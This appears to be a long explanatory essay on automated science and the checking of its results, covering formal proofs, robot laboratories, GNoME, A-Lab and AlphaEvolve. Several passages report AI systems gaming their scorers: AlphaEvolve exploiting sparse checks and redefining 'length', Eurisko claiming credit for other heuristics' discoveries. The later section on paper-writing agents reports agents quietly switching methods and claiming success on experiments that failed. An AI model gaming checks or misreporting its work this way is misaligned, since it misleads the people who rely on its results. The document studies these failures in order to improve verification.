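HOL Light has ten basic rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. A kernel of a few hundred lines applies the rules, and only the kernel can mark a statement as a theorem. The rest of the software can search for proofs by any method, but every step has to go through the kernel. A bug elsewhere might stop HOL Light from finding a proof, but it should not produce a false theorem. People therefore have to trust a small program instead of reading half a million lines.

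They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Flyspeck represents a packing as a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, and proves that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1:

number of centres within distance *r* of the origin ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

Dividing by *r*³ turns this into an upper bound on density of π/√18 + *c*/*r*. The second term approaches zero as *r* grows, leaving π/√18, or about 0.74. If someone had instead written "for every *r* there is a *c*", the statement would be trivial, since you could choose a large enough *c* for each *r*. HOL Light would still accept the proof.

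The definitions matter just as much. Gonthier first proved the four-colour theorem for hypermaps, an abstract way of representing maps. A reader would have had to read about 5,000 lines of combinatorics to confirm that this was the real theorem. He then proved a version about ordinary regions of the plane, which cut the necessary reading to about 200 lines. Readers do not have to check the other 60,000 or so lines for correctness.

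Someone also has to audit the checker and how people have used it. Mark Adams replayed the main part of Flyspeck in another program, HOL Zero, which makes an error in HOL Light's reasoning very unlikely. Hales thinks the weakest link is a statement about the list of graphs, which the team translated by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light. Adams advises auditors to assume that whoever wrote a formal proof may have exploited a flaw on purpose. The advice also suits automated systems, since one of Eurisko's heuristics got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

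A correct formal proof may still not explain why a theorem is true. The mathematician Pierre Deligne told Szpiro, "I believe in a proof if I understand it." In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Robin Thomas, who had helped to simplify the proof, wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". Gonthier found that formalisation can help, because spelling out every step led him to simplifications and a new way of defining which maps can lie flat. But he gained these insights by writing the proof, and someone who only runs the checker learns only that the theorem is true. When AI systems write the formal proof, as they did for several large Lean proofs in 2026, people have to get that understanding some other way.

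## Robot laboratories and predicted materials, 2004 to 2026

A proof checker can verify a theorem without anyone reading the proof. Claims about yeast or crystals have to be tested by experiment, but robots can run many experiments without human help. If software could also plan the experiments and interpret the results, people would only have to decide what to look for.

### Adam and Eve

Ross King and colleagues described the idea of a robot scientist in 2004 and later built one, Adam, at Aberystwyth University in Wales. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge.

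Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists believed that certain chemical reactions took place in yeast, but did not know which genes encoded the enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions) responsible for them. They called these orphan enzymes. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, describe how Adam looked for the missing genes:

1. It started with a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals.
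2. It used standard bioinformatics software and databases to suggest genes that might encode each orphan enzyme.
3. It worked out how to test each suggestion. If a gene encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast to extra chemicals linked to the reaction.
4. It took yeast strains from a freezer, grew them with and without those chemicals, and measured the cloudiness of each culture at least every half hour to see how fast the yeast was growing.
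5. It compared the growth curves and calculated whether the differences were statistically significant.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and recorded 26,495 growth curves. It confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Six others already had strong support in the literature, and Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. One of the remaining two was probably wrong, and the result for the other was not statistically significant.

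Growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so biologists rechecked some of the results by hand. Adam had proposed three genes for an enzyme that fungi use to make the amino acid lysine. The biologists purified the protein from each gene and found that all three could carry out the enzyme's reaction, which may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle. One of the three was among the six that already had support, so this direct test covered only two of the 12 new findings.

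Every orphan enzyme Adam studied was a known gap in biology, so any correct answer was useful and nobody had to sort the results by how interesting they were. DENDRAL's results were useful for a similar reason, since each structure it identified was one a chemist had asked about. People also did much of the preparation for Adam's work. The University of Cambridge credits two of its researchers with helping to build the metabolic model and designing the basic format of the experiments.

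Adam was limited mainly by the narrow range of questions that could be expressed in its model. Reading did not limit it, since a biologist could have read 20 results in a day. Experiment time was not much of a limit either, because Adam could start over a thousand experiments a day and could have begun all its growth curves in about four weeks. King and colleagues called the knowledge Adam produced modest but not trivial.

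King's next robot, Eve, screened chemicals for possible drugs and used earlier results to choose what to test next. According to Musslick and colleagues, its most significant discovery was that triclosan, a toothpaste ingredient, may help against malaria. Here too, people had chosen the question in advance. The next limit would be clinical trials, as with Swanson's medical hypotheses.

### GNoME's list of crystals

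In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced a much larger set of candidates. Its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures that seemed more stable than the alternatives in existing databases.

A compound is stable, in the sense GNoME used, if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by forming other compounds. For example, suppose the pure elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and the compound AB has an energy of −1 per atom. The four atoms in a unit of a new compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −0.5 per atom. A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is below −0.5 per atom. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest possible energies the convex hull.

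In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues generated over a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. They also proposed chemical formulas without structures and tried 100 random structures for each promising formula. They used a neural network to estimate the candidates' energies and filter out most of the candidates. They then calculated the energies of the rest with density functional theory, a slower method based on quantum mechanics, and trained the network on the results before the next round. The share of the network's selected structures that passed this calculation rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% after six rounds.

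The 2.2 million structures also had to be compared with one another, because the atoms in one new compound can have a lower energy in another. After this comparison, about 381,000 new structures remained on the hull, and Merchant and colleagues labelled these stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them, or about 0.2%. This share is weak evidence of the failure rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

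GNoME scored compounds by their calculated energy. This score was only a proxy for whether a chemist could make the compound, and it did not measure whether the compound was interesting.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined by hand the first 250 entries in a published selection and ten random entries from the full list, which then had 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once.

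All ten random entries closely resembled known crystals. One entry in the published selection, K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, was almost identical to a known compound with phosphorus in place of arsenic. Such pairs often have the same structure, so the prediction was not very surprising.

Some entries were not credible. TbSmF₃₀ had far more fluorine than its two metals could bind, and its predicted structure contained separate fluorine molecules. A more common problem was that GNoME assigned very similar elements separate fixed positions in the crystal. Terbium and samarium are so alike that they would almost certainly mix at random. The energy calculation did not account for this because it applied to absolute zero, while chemists make crystals at high temperatures, which favour disorder.

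The list also included 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the list. Merchant and colleagues had suggested some of their other compounds as battery electrolytes, but Cheetham and Seshadri thought the ones they saw would probably not be stable enough at battery voltages.

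Google DeepMind replied, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper," according to 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*. It pointed out that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. This supports the predictions' credibility but does not address the objections about novelty and usefulness. Cheetham and Seshadri had called the underlying approach sound and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not found any.

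They considered it impractical to filter almost 400,000 entries by hand. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each would need about 32 working years. But simple rules could shorten the list. One rule would remove the 18,138 entries that contain the scarcest radioactive elements, and another could treat similar metals as interchangeable.

### A-Lab's 17 days

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a group in Berkeley, California, reported on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, gave it 58 targets that were on or very near the hull. For each target, A-Lab worked as follows:

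1. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model chose a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and ground up the product.
3. An instrument recorded the product's X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged.
4. Software worked out which compounds could have produced the pattern. If the target made up more than half of the sample, A-Lab counted it as a success.
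5. Otherwise, another program used the reactions A-Lab had observed so far to choose a better recipe.

In one case, the starting powders had turned into two phosphates that had little tendency to react further. A-Lab found a route that avoided them and increased the yield of the target by about 70%.

Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists soon disputed on social media whether the compounds were new, according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University publication. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) then reanalysed the diffraction data for the 41 compounds and two more that the Berkeley group had made with some manual work, and concluded that none were new.

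They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 cases that the Berkeley group had classed as full successes. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly. In 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, but there was no evidence that the sample was ordered. Three were already known compounds.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed manual work, shows how such an error can arise. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The sample's unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way down that range. A random mixture with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom would give the same result. The ordered compound would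 have produced extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, and the sample's pattern had none.

Five other samples probably belonged to a family of lead compounds related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues argued that A-Lab's builders had to show that a target could explain a pattern and also rule out known compounds that explained it equally well.

The reanalysis was also limited, because Leeman and colleagues had to read the measurements off published graphs. They did not claim that their fits were definitive.

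The Berkeley group answered in an *Author Correction* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2026), writing that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, and reviewers checked the analysis. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes from 57 targets.

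The explanation about novelty is not entirely convincing, because the original paper stated that, to the best of the group's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. The count of 36 also depends on accepting partly disordered versions of a target as successes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reasonably concludes that A-Lab showed that a laboratory can run such a campaign automatically, but that claims about what A-Lab made should follow the correction.

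A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but more than two years passed between publication and the correction. More furnaces would not have settled the dispute sooner, because they would only have produced more samples whose identity was in doubt. A-Lab therefore had an evaluation bottleneck for claims of new materials.

### How many predictions hold up

Later work has tested more predictions under stricter rules. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. They used an electric arc to melt the elements together and compared the products' diffraction patterns with those of both ordered and disordered structures.

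Eight of the 34 formed as ordered or nearly ordered compounds. Three had already appeared in the literature, and three were entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Of the other two, one had a composition that chemists had listed in 1974 without a structure, and the other had a new composition but a structure already known for the same elements.

Ten more targets formed disordered versions of the predicted compound, or at least gave no clear evidence of the predicted order. If Di Gianluca and colleagues had counted these as successes, roughly as the Berkeley group did, their success rate would have risen from 24% to 53%. Much of the gap between their result and A-Lab's 63% may therefore come from how the two groups defined success.

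*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) used a model that predicts whether chemists can make a compound, based on its composition and structure. Seven of 16 targets formed, although most had the same structure as a known compound. In a preliminary attempt with a model that considered only composition, none of nine targets formed.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also review older tests of predicted compounds. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 from a family whose chemistry was well understood, while Narayan and colleagues made none of their 15.

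| Test | Targets tried | Targets made | Made and not previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline* | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |

These tests measured whether a compound formed, and someone would still have to find a use for it. Only a tiny share of predicted compounds have even been made. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, put the number at several hundred out of millions when it was published.

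Better filters could raise the yield. In the 2026 test, 11 targets met three conditions: they lay below the hull in one database, they had less than a 20% chance of being disordered according to a model, and they kept their shape under small vibrations in a simulation. Eight of the 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues identified these conditions after seeing the results, so the filter will probably do worse on new targets. But it needs no new quantum-mechanical calculations and no chemist to review the candidates.

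### When an experiment can replace a judge

An experiment can replace human judgment of correctness only if software can interpret the result reliably. Adam's measurements were easy to interpret because cloudiness is a simple measure of how much yeast has grown. A-Lab's instrument also recorded its patterns automatically, but several compounds could explain the same pattern, and the software often did not check the right alternatives.

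In three of the 2026 samples, ordered and disordered structures fitted the measurements equally well. Two of these samples contained iron and cobalt, whose atoms differ by only one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically. Ordering the two metals would add peaks at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. No person or program, however careful, could tell the structures apart from such data, so chemists would need a different measurement.

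Experiments also cannot establish novelty. Di Gianluca and colleagues found the earlier reports of their three known compounds only when they searched the literature more thoroughly. One of these compounds was in the main database of known crystals, but the database that supplied predictions still labelled it theoretical. The AI system MatterGen proposed a compound whose disordered form chemists had first made in 1971. A similar problem arose with Adam's six supposed orphans. Literature searches are getting easier to automate, and Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude for some of theirs.

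### The time experiments take

A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would need more than 300 years to attempt all 381,000 materials on GNoME's list, about ten times as long as a chemist would need to read the list at ten minutes per entry. Some combinatorial methods can make up to about 10,000 samples a day, but no single method can make every kind of material.

With enough funding, a hundred laboratories like A-Lab could attempt the whole list in about three years, at a rate of about 335 targets a day. Musslick and colleagues note that specialised equipment often costs millions of dollars and is hard to reuse in other fields. If a crystallographer needed two hours to check each target, the project would require more than 80 crystallographers working full time, and evaluation could become the bottleneck again.

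Slow chemical reactions limit how much robots can speed up materials synthesis. In the corrected A-Lab paper, they account for 11 of the 17 clear failures. A-Lab held its samples at full temperature for only four hours. When Szymanski and colleagues reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Longer heating might have produced others, but each furnace would then have processed fewer samples.

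## Language-model systems with and without an automatic scorer, 2022 to 2026

A-Lab had to heat a powder for hours and then identify the product. A machine can often run a candidate computer program in seconds and get a clear result. Since 2023, this has let researchers use large language models to search for algorithms and mathematical objects without anyone looking at most of the candidates. Other systems use similar models to propose hypotheses or write whole papers, which no program can reliably grade.

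### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

The forerunner was Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022), which looked only for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). As Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point out, it accepted only methods that passed an exact algebraic check. The company's next system, FunSearch (2023), could work on other problems because its candidates were programs. It runs in a loop:

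1. A person writes a scorer and a simple starting program.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
3. The scorer runs each new program and grades what it produces.
4. The programs with the highest scores become the examples for the next round.

AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same loop as FunSearch on a larger scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch rewrote one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts, because it uses stronger models and gives them more feedback. FunSearch's scorer had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many.

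Calling a language model is slow compared with testing a graph or a set of points, so Georgiev and colleagues usually asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for a good object instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the model can then lead to millions of quick tests.

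### What they found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in line on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points are in line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different, so (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) are in line. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

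The scorer only had to check for lines and count points, so nobody needed to referee the result. Nobody had to judge whether a larger cap set was interesting either, because mathematicians had studied the problem for decades.

A method for multiplying matrices is just as easy to check. The usual way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor got this down to 47, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes as the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon gave a version that does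 not need complex numbers.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, applying it at six levels would take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of steps for *N* rows at roughly *N* to the power 2.792, compared with an exponent of about 2.807 for Strassen's method. Theorists know methods with much lower exponents, but they are impractical for matrices of any realistic size.

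Georgiev and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from across mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. For some of the 36, mathematicians had already proved that the known result was the best possible.

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of the results, while the team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. The system was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas. Georgiev and colleagues think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and more checking would not change that.

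For the problems AlphaEvolve can handle, the limit seems to have been people's time. Georgiev and colleagues write that they stopped where they did because of "human time and paper length constraints", not a lack of computing power. But that time included choosing problems, writing scorers and writing up results, so only part of it was spent on evaluation.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

Evolved programs exploited poor proxies long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 project that used simulated evolution to design brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. The winning designs applied so much force that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and gave them excellent scores. These brakes would have wrecked the aircraft, whereas the loopholes Eurisko found worked in the real tournament.

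Georgiev and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics. If a function must never be negative but the scorer checks it at only 1,000 points, AlphaEvolve can find a function that dips below zero between those points and scores better than any valid one.

In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that keeps falling as a procedure simplifies the singular points of a geometric shape. Such a quantity could help show that the procedure eventually finishes. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve used data that indicated how many steps had already taken place. A quantity based on a step counter falls at every step, whatever the shape, so it doesn't help in a proof.

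*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, a public system similar to AlphaEvolve, to find rules for choosing which items a language model should keep in its limited working memory. One evolved program sorted the items by importance but lacked the few characters of code needed to keep only the top ones. Asked for the best 100 of 1,000 items, it would return all 1,000. It scored well because the scorer did not check how many items it returned. The researchers found two programs with this fault, added a check on the number of items and ran the tests again.

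Once someone notices a flaw like this, a line or two of code can remove it for every later candidate. Noticing it is harder, because a high score looks the same whether the program has made a discovery or found a loophole. People therefore have to inspect the best results most suspiciously.

### What mathematicians still did

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians from outside Google who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They started more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over two a day each, and several of the mathematicians published papers on what they found. Most of the researchers who ran the study work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, but they report AlphaEvolve's failures in some detail.

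A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, some of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians did not try to read them all. They checked a chart of the best score every day or so and looked at pictures of the objects the programs had built. They examined only a few programs closely, so doubling the number of programs would have added little to their reading.

AlphaEvolve's users spent much more effort on getting the scorer right. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. A score that only counted planes did not show whether a six-plane attempt was close to working with five. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, with a high penalty for each edge missed. Other users had to close loopholes. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve defined a new type of list and changed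 what "length" meant for it. A second AI system checked for known loopholes before each experiment, but new ones still turned up often.

Users typically steered the work by running several short experiments and fixing the problems these revealed before starting one that would last for days. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who knew the subject. In one case they asked it for small sets of points with a certain property, and it fell well short of the best known construction. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it improved immediately and eventually matched that size to within a small error.

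Checking proofs took time as well. AlphaEvolve found several promising constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, Google's Deep Think wrote proofs about their size, and another system, AlphaProof, formalized one of them. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check them by hand.

People also recognised discoveries that the scorer could not detect. Quanta describes how Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large values of a quantity related to card shuffling. It ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. When the group worked out why, they found large higher-dimensional cubes inside a structure that mathematicians had studied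 for 50 years. The scorer did not measure cubes, so if nobody had read the program, the group would have had a good score but missed the more interesting result.

### Systems that write papers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. The system generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper, which a language model then reviews. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $15 a paper. The system can check whether its code runs and measure how well a method performs, but no program can measure whether the paper is worth reading.

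In 2025 the developers chose three papers from a second version of the system and submitted them to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Human reviewers accepted one. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned, and judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The one-in-three acceptance rate does not measure how often the system produces publishable papers, because the developers had picked the three from a larger number and workshops are easier to get into than conferences.

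Google's AI co-scientist (2025) proposes hypotheses for a research goal that a scientist sets. Several copies of a language model suggest ideas, criticise them and compare them in a tournament, and the system then refines the winners. The tournament is a kind of scorer, but another language model does the judging. Experts rated the output for 11 research goals at about 3.6 out of 5 for novelty and 3.1 for impact. Laboratory tests supported some of its suggestions, including existing drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. Those tests covered only a few ideas that scientists had selected, so they do not give a success rate.

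Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in 2025, analyses a data set for up to 12 hours and writes a report. At its developers' request, independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and found 79.4% accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. Interpretations are usually what make a report interesting. If errors were independent, a report with 20 statements would have about a 1% chance of being entirely correct, so a user would have to check every statement.

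*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, classes both The AI Scientist and the AI co-scientist as systems whose output people still have to verify. Verification can take longer than producing the output. According to Kong and colleagues, a system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. A referee who spent three hours on each paper would need 300 hours to review them all.

Failures during the research, as well as a shortage of referees, held these systems back. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers, starting from ideas the two had checked with researchers who had written related work. Three attempts failed before there was a paper to review. In one, the agent had to train a complicated new model, ran out of time after 1% of the training and switched to a simpler, familiar method that no longer tested the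 idea. Agents also reported success when an experiment had plainly failed.

The fourth paper reported that a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training did not work well. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted it and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one person reviewed it, and the person considered it borderline. More reviewers would not have helped the other three attempts succeed, but a supervisor might have saved one of them by noticing the change of method early.

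### How far checking lags behind

Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out at least one stage of research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had a reported method for checking whether a result was new. When records are missing, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the system did, which makes each candidate slower to evaluate.

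Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Only one of the nine, a materials laboratory that did not use a language model, had a check from outside the loop. These figures come from a small sample, and two readers often disagreed about how to classify a system's autonomy and novelty checks. They agreed more often about what the developers had released.

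Kong and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2026 and found that, at every stage from ideas to publicity, AI systems could usually produce something plausible faster than they could show that it was correct. Checking lags behind production partly because so much of the output is poor. Kong and colleagues also found that research code often implemented the wrong method and that fully automatic systems did not consistently meet the standards of major conferences.

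### Good ideas that did not work out

Reviewers can also misjudge ideas when they have enough time. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford asked more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write or review research ideas. The reviewers, who did not know the source of each idea, rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same group tested whether the ideas lived up to their ratings. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.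 The model's ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

A written proposal therefore seems to be a poor proxy for a result, and judging ideas by their proposals overrates language models more than people. The models may be good at writing ideas that sound new but overlook practical problems that an experienced researcher would expect. With only 43 projects, the size of the difference is uncertain. But if it holds up, hiring more people to rate proposals would not produce many more good results, because someone still has to carry out the experiments, which at 100 hours each take far longer than reading the proposals.

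### Surprise as a measure of interest

If people cannot read every result, a program might choose which ones to show them. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a data set without being given a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and uses the result to decide what to try next. It chooses between directions by measuring how much each result changes the probability that a language model assigns to the hypothesis.

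The measure is Bayesian surprise. The system asks the model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, and the model answers "true" *a* times. It then shows the model the result of the experiment and asks *n* more times, getting *b* "true" answers. It represents the model's belief before and after as two beta distributions, curves that show how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is:

before: Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *n* − *a*)

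after: Beta(1 + *a* + *b*, 1 + 2*n* − *a* − *b*)

The average of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second curve from the first, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the original version of AutoDiscovery, a result counted as surprising only if the average also crossed 0.5, meaning that the model's estimate changed from likely to unlikely or the reverse.

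Here are two hypothetical results with *n* = 30, the number Agarwal and colleagues used in their main experiments:

| "True" before | "True" after | Average before | Average after | Bayesian surprise | Counts as surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.0 | No |

The second result changes the model's belief a good deal but leaves it closer to "true" than to "false". A cut-off like this throws away useful information about near misses. In February 2026 the developers replaced the cut-off with a reward that rises smoothly with the change in the average. They also let the model answer "maybe true" or decline to answer.

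The formula combines the old and new answers because a language model does not do so by itself. In one test, GPT-4o's average belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After reading 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected if its earlier answers had no influence. Combining both sets of answers gave 0.74.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four rewards. Three of these came from asking the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject then judged each hypothesis, rating its interest and usefulness from 0 to 1.

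| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was by far the best method for finding results that surprised people, but no better than the others for finding results that interested them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too subjective to guide a search. Gangloff's finding that mathematicians largely agree about which theorems matter suggests this is too pessimistic. The judges may have known too little about the subjects. Agarwal and colleagues call them domain experts, but recruited them through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and a typical judge assessed 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes.

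A search for surprising results also tends to select faulty experiments. Two annotators on the project checked 175 experiments on one data set and found that the code worked as intended in 98% of them. If 10% of sound experiments and half of faulty ones gave surprising results, about 9% of the surprising results would come from faulty code, even though only 2% of all the experiments were faulty. Someone would still have to check the surprising results, but that would be far fewer than checking every experiment.

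### Does a stricter verifier help?

The evidence so far compares different systems on different tasks, so it cannot separate the effect of checking from other differences. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, published in November 2026, Chen, Zhang and Zhang tried to isolate this effect by keeping the proposals the same and changing only the strictness of the verifier, the program that decides which proposals may go forward. They registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

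They used two practical problems. One was scheduling factory orders. The other was deciding how much computing work vehicles should send to roadside units, based on the movements of taxis in Beijing. For each problem they ran 100 trials:

1. A small language model proposed 20 rules, with feedback from the standard verifier. A random generator produced another 20.
2. Lenient, standard and strict verifiers each screened the same two sets of rules. The strict one added a stress test, such as assuming the worst radio reception for every task.
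3. From the rules that passed each verifier, the system chose the one that did best on training data.
4. It then tested the chosen rule once on new data.

Chen and colleagues predicted that the model's advantage over random proposals would grow as the verifier became stricter. To confirm that the verifiers differed, they first ran each one on 429 test rules, many of them random.

| | Lenient | Standard | Strict |
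|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: test rules rejected | 0% | 1.7% | 10.9% |
| Scheduling: model's advantage over random | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Vehicles: test rules rejected | 34.8% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Vehicles: model's advantage over random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The prediction failed. The increase for scheduling was too small to distinguish from chance, though the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The advantage for vehicles shrank significantly. In one trial, the stress test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on the new data, and the rule that replaced it scored zero.

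The title claims more than this result supports. The lenient and standard verifiers led to the same choice in 199 of 200 trials, so the experiment barely compared them. For vehicles, even the strict verifier rejected only four more of the 310 test rules than the lenient one. The system also chose among the surviving rules the same way every time. The experiment therefore tested a slightly stricter filter rather than a better scorer, which is what made AlphaEvolve's search possible.

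The model's advantage over random proposals is also an odd measure of discovery quality, because it falls if the rules chosen from random proposals get better. That seems to have happened for vehicles. The advantage fell by 0.040, but the rules chosen from the model's proposals got worse by only about 0.016 on average. This implies that the strict verifier improved the rules chosen from random proposals by about 0.024.

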